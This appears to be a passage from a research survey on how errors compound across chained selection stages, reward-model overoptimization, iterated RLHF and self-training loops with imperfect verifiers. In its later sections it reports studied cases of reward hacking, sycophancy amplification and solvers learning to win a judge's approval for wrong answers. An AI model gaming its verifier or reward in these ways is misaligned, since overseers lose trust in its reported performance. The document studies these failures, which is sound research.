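Lagziel and Lehrer call the cause "self-induced slack". When the government uses the basic test alone, the threshold is 1.026, which nobody with a risk below 0.776 can reach. Sending 10% of people to the new test lowers the threshold to 0.934, which anyone with a risk above 0.684 can reach. The new test then has to separate people whose risks differ by at most 0.32, but its errors span 0.4. Some people with risks between 0.695 and 0.776 now receive treatment.

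The loss also depends on discarding the basic test's score. If the government kept that score, it could ignore the new test and treat the 5% with the highest basic scores, so the extra information could not make the result worse.

The loosened threshold does harm here because it is only slightly looser. If the basic test passed the top 20% and the new test chose a quarter of them, the average risk would be 0.931, better than with the basic test alone, because the more accurate test would do more of the selecting. But Lagziel and Lehrer prove that this remedy fails when places are scarce enough. For any limits that keep the new test from accepting nearly everyone or nearly no one it sees, there is a final acceptance rate below which the basic test alone is better, however accurate the new test is.

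When the first stage keeps 6% of people and 3% are finally treated, the two-stage process is worse, since a smaller share of the people it treats lies above any given level of risk. The result reverses when most people are treated, which in this example means more than about 70%. The same reasoning applies when two referees must both approve a paper, since this is equivalent to a two-stage chain.

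### Why very many stages can succeed

Lagziel and Lehrer also prove that selection approaches perfection as the number of stages grows, even if every stage uses an equally noisy test. They hold the final acceptance rate fixed, so each stage rejects only a small share of the candidates. The result holds whether all stages use the same threshold or each stage passes the same fraction of its candidates.

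The basic test shows why. The people who should receive treatment are those with a risk above 0.95. Suppose the government repeats the test many times, with a new error each time, and rejects anyone who ever scores below 0.70. The error is never below −0.25, so nobody above 0.95 can fail. Everyone below 0.95 has some chance of failing each test. A person with a risk of 0.90 has a 10% chance of failing each test and a 0.5% chance of passing all of the first fifty. A person with a risk of 0.94 has only a 2% chance of failing each test, which leaves a 36% chance of passing fifty tests in a row but less than a 2% chance of passing two hundred.

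This argument requires several assumptions:

- **Bounded noise.** The error needs a lower limit, so that a threshold exists that good candidates can't miss.
- **Fresh noise.** Each test's error must be independent of the person's risk and of the errors in the other tests. Otherwise, repeating the test may not eliminate a person whom it overrates.
- **Patience.** Early thresholds must be lenient. If the first stage rejects some of the best candidates, no later stage can recover them.

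A lower limit on the error is sufficient for selection to approach perfection, but not always necessary. Without one, every good candidate risks an unlucky score at each stage, so the shared threshold has to fall as the number of stages grows. Eventually only extreme negative errors cause rejections. The outcome then depends on the lower tail of the noise, rather than the upper tail as in best-of-n. With normally distributed noise, selection still approaches perfection, although extremely slowly. With power-law noise, a long enough chain selects nearly at random.

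### Fresh noise and shared error

Han's ceiling and Lagziel and Lehrer's theorem are consistent if we distinguish the errors that stages share from those they don't. In the repeated basic test, people above 0.95 always pass and everyone else sometimes fails, so there is no blind spot. But people just below 0.95 rarely fail, so repeating the test removes them slowly. After k tests, the people who have wrongly passed every test make up 1/(2(k + 1)) of the population, or about 1% after fifty tests. This share shrinks according to Han's 1/kᵇ law, with b = 1.

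Suppose that every test also makes the same error C for a given person, perhaps because all the tests misread the same symptom. Each score is then V + C plus fresh noise. Lagziel and Lehrer's theorem now applies to V + C, so a very long chain selects the 5% of people with the highest V + C. If C is equally likely to be anything from −0.25 to +0.25, their average risk is 0.925, exactly the same as using the basic test once, because the chain removes all the fresh noise but none of the common error. A blind spot is an extreme case, in which C is so large that every check accepts the answer.

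Aksu states that if all the checks are functions of the same evidence, no combination of them can be more reliable than the best decision based on that evidence. Asking one verifier the same question repeatedly therefore removes only the randomness in its replies. Running the code, consulting a source or asking a different model may provide new evidence. If the verdicts also train the generator, it may learn to produce more of the errors that all the checks miss.

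Tests of AI verifiers suggest that they share some errors with the solvers they check. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and compared the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepted with the accuracy of all the solver's answers. The improvement was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked those of a different model family. It also shrank as the solver's and verifier's own answers became more alike. Part of the effect may arise because models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, so errors in those solutions may already have survived one check by the same model.

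Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer as well as a different model.

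## Successive rounds of optimization outside the proxy's training range

Extremal error can build up from one stage of a chain to the next. Reward training moves the policy away from the answers that raters compared, and a reranker then picks the most extreme of the new policy's answers. If the reranker's score is based on the same early comparisons, its error grows the further earlier stages have moved the policy from those answers.

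Developers usually respond by working in rounds, with a new reward model for each round that learns from comparisons of the current policy's answers.

### A proxy that is accurate only near the start

Suppose that answers differ in a single feature z, such as how detailed they are, measured from the starting policy's average. Among that policy's answers, z is normal with variance 0.5, and an answer's worth is

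V = z − 0.2z².

A more detailed reward model helps at first and harms later. A linear reward model trained on many of the starting answers learns U = z plus a constant, which has a correlation of 0.98 with the goal on those answers.

Exponential tilting by this score raises the average of z without changing its spread. Because the variance is 0.5, shifting the average by m produces a KL divergence of m², so the distance d = √KL equals the shift. The average score rises by d, while the average worth changes by d − 0.2d². Worth peaks at d = 2.5, 1.25 points above its starting level, and returns to that level at d = 5, while the score keeps rising. The comparisons contained little evidence of this decline because only about one starting answer in 5,000 has a z above 2.5.

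A new reward model, trained on answers centred at d, would learn a slope of 1 − 0.4d. At d = 1 it would still reward detail, though less, and beyond d = 2.5 it would penalize detail. Retraining the reward model would therefore stop the policy at the peak, or bring it back if it had overshot. But retraining could not raise the peak, because the goal itself declines beyond that point.

### How the goal rises and falls with distance

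Gao and colleagues measured such curves for language models. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the goal and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled them to a variance of 1.

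The gain in gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own fitted α and β. For best-of-n, α is the gain per unit of distance at the very start. For reinforcement learning, it is the average gain per unit at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. Gao and colleagues measure regressional error by how far α falls below the score's own slope. The coefficient β describes how quickly the gain per unit falls as the policy moves away from the start, which they attribute mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β shrank as the models grew. Larger models did better because they stayed accurate further from the start.

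Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) = 2.5 | e^(α/β − 1) = 54.6 |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) = 1.25 | β × e^(α/β − 1) = 10.9 |
| Distance where the gain is used up | α/β = 5 | e^(α/β) = 148 |

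The columns compare the shapes of the curves, not the merits of the methods, because the methods use KL divergence at very different rates. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked far more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 draws, and its predictions fit results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw in that its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes the flaw, but that version extrapolated worse.

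A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping optimization early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy directly on the comparisons. They used GPT-4's preference for the model's summaries over human-written ones as the goal. With weak KL constraints, most models did best within the first quarter of a pass through the data and then got worse. The formula with log d fitted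 these results well, but a quadratic in d, as in the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact form of the loss.

In some recent runs, the gold score shows a plateau instead of a hump. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters were trained for 600 steps under a KL penalty. The gold score stopped rising and then fell by at most 0.1 standard deviations, although 41% to 66% of the total gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. The researchers attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, and the decline was larger in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty.

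### The formula for k rounds

If the developer renews the reward model between rounds, each round can start on a new curve. Gao and colleagues work this out for reinforcement learning. They divide a total distance d into k rounds of length d/k, each of which gains

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up k such rounds gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Renewal therefore adds βd log k to the gain from a single round. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10:

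| Rounds | Distance per round | Gain per round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 11.4 |

Without the β term, the policy would gain αd = 10 points. The β term removes 4.6 of those points with one round and 1.8 with four rounds. The last row can't be right, because there the β term adds to the gain instead of reducing it. This happens because the formula has an infinite slope at zero, which would make the gain grow without limit as the rounds became shorter. Gao and colleagues therefore expect the formula to hold only up to some maximum number of rounds, which they did not determine.

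The same split works for the best-of-n curve. Each round gains (d/k)(α − βd/k), and the total is

R(d) = d(α − βd/k),

so k rounds divide the loss by k. At d = 3, one round gains 1.2 points and four rounds gain 2.55. The two formulas disagree about long distances. Four rounds always remove three quarters of the loss in the best-of-n version. In the logarithmic version they remove 60% of it at d = 10, but only 35% at d = 50. Since Rafailov and colleagues found that both forms fitted their data about equally well, predictions of what renewal would achieve far from the start are uncertain.

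### The two assumptions

Gao and colleagues assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances of the rounds add up.

Constant coefficients imply that a proxy pointing the right way could keep raising the goal at the original rate. This is sometimes plausible. For example, a first reward model might reward both accuracy and flattery, and a second one, trained on comparisons of flattering answers, might reward accuracy alone. The assumption fails in the example with the single feature z, where the best-of-n version predicts a gain of 3.75 points from four rounds at a total distance of 5, but no policy can gain more than 1.25 points by shifting the average of z.

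Distances add only if the rounds push in the same direction. Gao and colleagues assumed that they add because KL divergence in their training runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root, the distance, grew steadily. But each run used a single reward model. An updated reward model may push in another direction, or even backwards if it corrects an earlier excess. In the normal model, four rounds of length 2.5 in unrelated directions end at a distance of 5 from the start, because the divergences add instead of their square roots. For best-of-n, adding the distances overestimates the total even if every round uses the same score. One round of best-of-4 covers a distance of 0.8. Four such rounds are equivalent to best-of-256, which covers 2.1, not 3.2.

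Two equally accurate reward models can train policies to behave very differently. Wang, Du and colleagues trained two reward models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, on comparisons from the same pool, and matched their accuracy at 79.8%. Policies trained against the Qwen-based model invented details in response to 97% to 100% of questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist. Policies trained against the Llama-based model did so for 17% to 30% of these questions, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. A developer who switched from one reward model to the other between rounds would partly reverse the effects of the first round.

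The formula also implies that renewing the reward model does not reduce the regressional error in α, because k enters only through the β term. This conclusion depends on the second assumption, that the distances add. In the earlier example of four tilting stages, the errors were fresh and independent, so they pushed in different directions, and the gain per unit of distance rose from 1 after the first stage to about 1.26 after the fourth. If renewed reward models repeat each other's errors, the distances do add, and the regressional loss per unit of distance stays the same.

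### A test with four rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the whole procedure for four rounds. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold standard. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, a new reward model learned from the labels, and the policy trained for 6,000 steps. The researchers repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds and compared three sets of choices:

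- **Data.** The new reward model could learn from the latest comparisons only, from all comparisons so far, or from a sample of all rounds that kept the total constant.
- **Reward.** The policy could train on the latest reward model, on the average or the minimum of all reward models so far, or on a single model with their averaged weights.
- **Starting point.** Each round could begin from the original policy, from the previous round's policy, or from a mixture of the previous round's starting and final weights.

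Overoptimization shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats of divergence and fell below the starting policy's. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original weights kept a positive gold score even at high divergence, under every method of combining the data. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds, and for most methods the gains flattened after the third. The k-round formula also predicts diminishing returns. In the example with d = 10, the second round adds 1.4 points, the third 0.8 and the fourth 0.6.

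Pooling all the comparisons worked best, with the clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. Part of the benefit comes from more data, since a pooled fourth-round model was trained on about four times as many comparisons as a first-round model. But models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, which was trained on the same number. This suggests that which policy wrote the answers also matters. Wolf and colleagues did not test a single round with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, which would have isolated the effect of more data.

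Combining reward models did not work as well as pooling. With 70 million parameters, averaging the models' scores or weights did no better than using the latest model. With 160 million, policies trained on the average or minimum score did almost as well as the pooled version by the fourth round.

The starting point mattered most for policies that had already overoptimized. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Their answers had also lost much of their variety, which left less for a better reward model to select from. Mixing the weights gave steady improvement on average, but the worst seeds did not recover. The k-round formula omits these effects of earlier rounds on later ones, because in the formula a round's gain depends only on its own length.

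Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, but the formula describes a different procedure. With restarts, the distances of the rounds don't sum, because each round discards the previous policy and keeps only the raters' comparisons of its answers. Those comparisons make the next reward model accurate in the region where optimization leads. Continuing each round from the last policy, the procedure closest to the formula, did worst. Wolf and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for renewing the reward model, but little support for the formula's arithmetic.

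Small amounts of overoptimization remained after four rounds in every configuration. Average scores could also hide a mismatch. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the two drew apart again at high divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first.

### Fifteen generations in production

Meta has used a similar procedure on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of chat models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each generation, the company collected new conversations, had annotators compare answers, trained reward models and updated the chat model. The paper compares this to climbing a hill whose shape is known only near the current position, with steps large enough to make progress but small enough to avoid overfitting.

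The developers trained with a reward model that scores each answer separately, and added a second reward model, which takes two answers together as input, to evaluate candidates. After the public launch, they tested eight new models on randomly selected users for seven days each. Seven of the eight increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 19.4% on a measure of engagement depth.

These tests show that a chain can keep improving a measured target through many renewals of the reward model. They don't show how much the renewals contributed, because Meta ran no parallel series with a fixed reward model, and later generations also had more data and new features such as image generation. Engagement is itself a proxy for what is good for users, and the tests would not reveal any gap between the two.

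### When a renewed reward model still fails

Renewal assumes that the reward model can learn from new comparisons without forgetting the old ones. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives an example in which it can't. The policy chooses points in a ten-dimensional space, where only points close to one target have high true worth. The reward model is a small neural network that retrains after each of 4,000 policy updates. Each time, it trains on the 50 most recent points, five of them new, all labelled with their true worth.

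The policy first approached the target and then drifted away, even though every label was correct. Larger reward models could substantially improve the outcome. A network too small to represent the true value everywhere must lose accuracy in one region to gain it in another, and optimization moves the policy to wherever the score is currently too high. A buffer of only 50 points makes this worse, because the network loses the data from regions the policy has left. Wolf and colleagues' result on pooling is consistent with this explanation.

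Gauthier and colleagues trace the failure to optimizing the policy as if the current reward model were permanent. Their remedy adjusts each answer's score by the amount that training the reward model on that answer would change it. If the answer is overrated, training on its label would lower the score, so the adjustment reduces the policy's incentive to produce it. Computing the adjustment exactly requires knowing the answer's true worth. A practical version instead penalizes answers whose score advantage over a reference answer fell in the latest retraining.

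Both versions were tested on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters over 500 rounds of best-of-8 selection and fine-tuning. A separate language model compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version with access to the true labels beat ordinary iterated training in 63% of comparisons. The practical version won 55%, a modest advantage, and nearly half of its comparisons were ties.

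### How much new data is worth

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but they could not find a clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one for the best gain that the data can support. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, it grows as

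√min(log M, K).

The derivation uses a simple model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of the responses relevant. Two limits then apply:

1. A policy that moves at most K nats from a starting policy that ignores rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information is.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about the others, so they are worth the average in expectation. The best of the 2pM exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) in expectation.

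The smaller limit applies. Aouad and colleagues construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when M and K are large, even with noisy labels. The useful budget is therefore around log(pM) nats. Some information goes unused below that budget, and exceeding it adds no attainable gain and makes overoptimization more likely.

The dependence on M, the number of comparisons, was tested with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, the peak gold score was found over best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws, on 128 prompts held out from training. For the smallest model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for a logarithmic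 law is much stronger than for the square root. For the two larger models, √(log M) had a small but statistically significant advantage over log M when the labels were free of noise. When noise reversed a third of the labels, neither was clearly better.

If each round adds the same number of comparisons and the developer pools them, the law implies quickly diminishing returns. After four rounds, M is four times as large as after one, which adds log 4, or about 1.4 nats, to the useful budget. With p = 1, going from 1,000 to 4,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by about 10%, and going from 75,000 to 300,000 raises it by 6%. For each round to add the same number of nats, it would have to multiply the total data by a constant factor. Measured gains may grow by a larger percentage because the fitted lines include a free constant.

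More training data can still make the proxy score much more reliable. When Wang, Du and colleagues selected the best of 64 answers, an average of 42% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in the gold score for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons. The average fell to 25% with 20,000 comparisons and 17% with 80,000.

The law and the k-round formula differ greatly on how much renewal can achieve. Under the formula, four rounds of a given length gain four times as much as one. Under the law, a fourfold gain requires 16 times the KL budget and 16 times log M, which would mean going from 1,000 comparisons to 10⁴⁸. The results differ because of what each assumes about how much information a comparison gives about answers that nobody has compared. In Aouad and colleagues' model it gives none, because all rewards are independent, and exceptionally good responses are rare. The formula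 assumes that after each round the policy can write better answers, and that new comparisons of those answers are as informative as the first ones.

Real training lies somewhere between these accounts. Aouad and colleagues always selected from answers by the original policy, so their experiments could not show the benefit of moving to a better pool. They leave choosing new comparisons based on earlier results as an open problem. In their model, this would help, but not by much. If all the responses are relevant and the labels have no noise, a developer with 10,000 comparisons can compare every pair among 141 responses, the best of which lies about 2.6 standard deviations above average. Comparing each new response with the best one so far would instead cover 10,001 responses and find one about 3.9 standard deviations above average. The upper limit stays the same, because the rewards of responses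 that nobody has compared remain unknown. If renewal brings larger gains than this, it must be because good answers resemble one another, so a policy trained on some of them produces more.

The recommended budget also doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, log M is about 12.6 nats, while the policies in Wolf and colleagues' experiments moved by hundreds of nats. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and exponential tilting on sampled answers and did not train a policy. Little of the divergence these two methods produce comes from changes that don't affect the score.

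### Error in the gold model, and mixed chains

In all the experiments with a gold reward model, the gold model both supplies the labels and measures success, so the results leave out any error that human raters would repeat in every round. With such raters, renewing the proxy would move the policy towards what they judge best instead of towards the goal. Gao and colleagues call the omission of this additional source of overoptimization the main limitation of their work.

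A gold model can also fail outside its own training range, and the measured curve would not show it. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten draws, it selected "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. From 30,000 draws, it selected an answer that described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water into its cavity, which scored 0.55. For this riddle, the gold score rose even though a person would consider the second answer wrong.

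Comparing more than one gold model shows roughly how large a gold model's errors are. Wang, Du and colleagues averaged two gold models from different families, which agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 test pairs. Two language models from a third family agreed with the average on 85% to 86%. These figures come from calibration pairs, and agreement could be lower on heavily optimized answers.

None of these experiments measured a chain that combines different kinds of optimizer, such as reinforcement learning followed by best-of-n. Gao and colleagues applied the two methods separately, and adding their distances would not predict their combined effect, because the distances aren't comparable. The best-of-n curve describes selection from the original policy's answers. After reinforcement learning, best-of-n would select from answers on which the reward model may already be past its peak,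 so α and β would have to be measured again for the trained policy.

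## When one stage's output trains the next

A renewed reward model brings new judgements into the chain from outside, but many training loops have no such input. They train the next model on the current model's answers, or on another model's evaluations of those answers, and nobody outside the loop checks this data. An error in the current model can then contribute to errors in the next one.

### A simple model of gain

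Let eₜ be the error after round t, such as how much more a model flatters its users than they would want on reflection. Suppose that each round passes on g times the existing error and adds some new noise x:

eₜ₊₁ = g × eₜ + xₜ₊₁.

The number g is the gain. If the loop starts without error, and each round's noise is independent with variance σ², the error variance after n rounds is

σ² × (1 − g²ⁿ)/(1 − g²),

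or nσ² when g = 1. After ten rounds, this gives:

| | g = 0.5 | g = 1 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance, in units of σ² | 1.3 | 10 | 85 |
| Share of the variance from the first round's noise | 3 in a million | 10% | 31% |
| Correlation between the errors of rounds nine and ten | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Total error if every round adds the same bias b | 2b | 10b | 26b |

When the gain is below 1, old errors fade and the variance levels off. At a gain of 1, errors add up as they do in a nested chain with independent noise. Above 1, errors grow geometrically, and the earliest ones matter most.

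Feedback also correlates the errors of different stages, even when each stage's own noise is independent. With a gain of 1, the ninth and tenth models share nearly all their error, so a developer who used one to check the other would miss most of it.

This model is only an illustration, because real errors have a ceiling, g can change as the error grows, and one loop can have a different gain for each kind of error. The value of g depends on how closely the next model imitates its training data, whether its weights carry over from the last round, whether selection favours the error or removes it, and how much of the data comes from outside the loop. If a fraction w of the training data is free of the error, and the model learns the average of the mixture, the gain is multiplied by 1 − w. A loop with a gain of 1.2 would then need more than a sixth of its data to be free of the error for the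 gain to fall below 1.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, derive an equation of the same form. In their loop, a model generates candidate answers, a verifier accepts some of them, and the model retrains on everything accepted so far. Retraining rewards accepted answers with strength η and charges for moving away from the current model. It can also charge, with strength λ, for moving away from a fixed base distribution. For any two answers, let the distortion be the amount by which their log-odds differ from those in the base distribution. Then

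new distortion = (old distortion + η × score difference)/(1 + λ),

so the gain is 1/(1 + λ).

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one was accepted early and scores 1 higher than the other, which has not yet been found. Let η = 1. Without an anchor (λ = 0), the score differences add up as in repeated tilting, and after ten rounds the ratio of the accepted answer's probability to the other's has grown by a factor of about 22,000. With λ = 0.25, the gain is 0.8 and this factor never exceeds e⁴, or about 55. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that, without an anchor, a good answer that the model could have produced at the start may never appear.

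### Models trained on their predecessors' answers

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows when each model trains on its predecessor's outputs. They first gave a model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or a mystical tone they call "bliss". That model wrote training examples for the next one, and so on. GPT-4o mini rated the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the rating rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

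When each new model started from the original weights and only imitated its predecessor's answers, traits mostly faded or held steady, which corresponds to a gain of 1 or less. With 250 or 1,000 examples per cycle, the bliss trait stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted for 20 cycles. In a version that used free-form documents instead of chat answers, only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait.

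Some of the exceptions look like noise. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that began with 24 examples, but faded almost to zero when the researchers added two more examples. It didn't grow in any of ten repeats from the same first model with new random seeds. Training sets of 30 or 40 examples add a lot of noise in each cycle, so a loop with a gain near 1 will occasionally drift upwards. Sycophancy is harder to explain this way, since it grew again in five of ten repeats. However, it grew in none of the repeats where the researchers also retrained the first model.

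Preference training behaved differently. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues trained the current model to prefer its own latest answers over the original model's, then started the next cycle from the resulting weights. Superstitious optimism and bliss grew over a wide range of settings, in some runs to the most extreme level. When each cycle restarted from the original model, they grew in only one configuration, and stopped growing there after the second cycle.

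This growth could come from a gain above 1, but a gain of 1 with a shared bias would also produce a steady rise, because every cycle pushed the model away from the same starting point. The two are hard to tell apart on a scale that ends at 100.

Amplifying a trait usually damaged the answers. In one imitation run, the damage was easy to notice because the answers ended up as strings of lucky emojis. Continued preference training is more worrying because coherence ratings often stayed high as the trait grew, although sentences became much shorter. The experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so they don't show what would happen in a large production pipeline.

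OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's production models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which favoured answers containing these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt.

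OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contained the words, later fine-tuning reused such answers, and the next model became more likely to produce the words. The company found many answers containing them in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had no comparison model trained without the reused answers, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the loop and how much from the reward itself.

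### Models that judge their own work

A feedback loop can also run through text, without any training. In an early demonstration, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 as both the author and the judge of college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the draft and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Three human annotators per essay scored the same drafts with the same rubric. The judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

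The same model's scores stayed close to the human scores when it judged each draft without seeing the conversation, so its general preferences in essays can't explain the gap. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, even if one of them saw more than before. Pan and colleagues suggest that sharing a history leads author and judge to misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 starting essays, the test could have missed a smaller gap. GPT-4 showed a milder form of the problem, and the human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds.

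Training with an imperfect judge can still produce real improvement, as Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) found in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on integration problems and used the original version of the model to judge whether each solution was correct. The judge accepted roughly 10% of wrong solutions, and this rate gradually rose during training. The model still improved when measured against known solutions. In a further experiment, the model also wrote its own practice problems. It reached 43% on the MIT Integration Bee qualifying exam, which the paper reports as an 8% improvement, and then levelled off.

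The loop could work because checking an integral is easier than finding one, so the judge supplied information that the solver had not yet used. One would expect a plateau once that information runs out, and Simonds and colleagues also attribute the plateau to the judge's limits.

The rate of false acceptance can rise even if the solver hasn't learned to deceive the judge. Suppose a solver gives 100 wrong answers and the judge accepts 10. If training removes half of the rejected ones and none of the accepted ones, 55 wrong answers remain. The judge still accepts 10 of them, so the rate rises from 10% to about 18% even though the solver makes fewer errors.

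The solver can also deceive the judge. On arithmetic puzzles, the researchers tried four instructions for the judge. With three of them, the solver found ways to win approval for wrong answers, and its reward stopped matching its true performance. With the most explicit instruction, the solver improved by about 20%, as much as with a formal checker.

### Mistakes that the checker accepts

A training loop can correct only the errors that its verifier rejects. Rajput and colleagues study a system in which a small model answers questions and a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. A stronger model replaces the rejected answers, and the small model trains on the replacements.

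Suppose the small model is wrong on 40% of questions and the verifier accepts 30% of its wrong answers. The verifier then rejects wrong answers on 28% of questions, which leads to corrections. Wrong answers on the remaining 12% reach users and never enter the training data. If training removes all the rejected errors and nothing else changes, the true error rate settles at 12% while the verifier finds no errors. In the simple model, rejected errors have a gain below 1 and accepted errors have a gain of 1, so only the accepted errors persist.

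General improvement can also fix some accepted errors, as a simulation with an artificial classification task showed. The small model began with an error rate of 44%, and the verifier accepted 76% of its errors, which gives a predicted floor of 33%. After eight rounds, the error rate for users was:

- 25% when the model trained only on corrections;
- 30% when it also trained on its accepted answers as if they were correct;
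- zero with a perfect verifier.

In the first case, the verifier's own estimate of the error rate was under 5%. Training on accepted answers teaches the model some of its own mistakes, but here the model still improved overall.

With real language models, the loop never improved the student, so Rajput and colleagues could not test the predicted floor. They did observe the misleading measurement. In one run on school mathematics, the true error rate moved between 14% and 32% while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%.

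A checker of constant quality can also become less adequate as a loop succeeds. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. Suppose half of all candidates are wrong, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 1% of wrong ones. As the model uses up the easy discoveries, more of its correct candidates repeat answers that it already has:

| Candidates that are both correct and new | Wrong share of what the loop adds |
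|---|---|
| 20% | 3% |
| 1% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 85% |

To keep the wrong share below 10% in the last case, the verifier could accept at most 0.02% of wrong candidates, a standard 50 times stricter. If the model then retrains on what it has collected, it becomes more likely to repeat the mistakes the verifier accepted. Anchoring the model to a base distribution limits this increase but does not remove the mistakes from the collection.

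The gain for accepted mistakes can depend on how common they already are. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse reinforcement learning with a verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Each accepted answer makes the policy more likely to produce similar answers, so accepted errors influence training in proportion to their share of accepted answers. In simulations, accuracy rose when errors made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. A second effect can strengthen or oppose this influence, depending on whether the features that separate correct answers from rejected ones also favour the accepted errors.

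They also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. They had first trained the model on a mix of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

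Even complete logs would not have exposed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete training record has the same distribution whether the accepted answers are all correct or partly wrong, because correctness never affects anything the loop records.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

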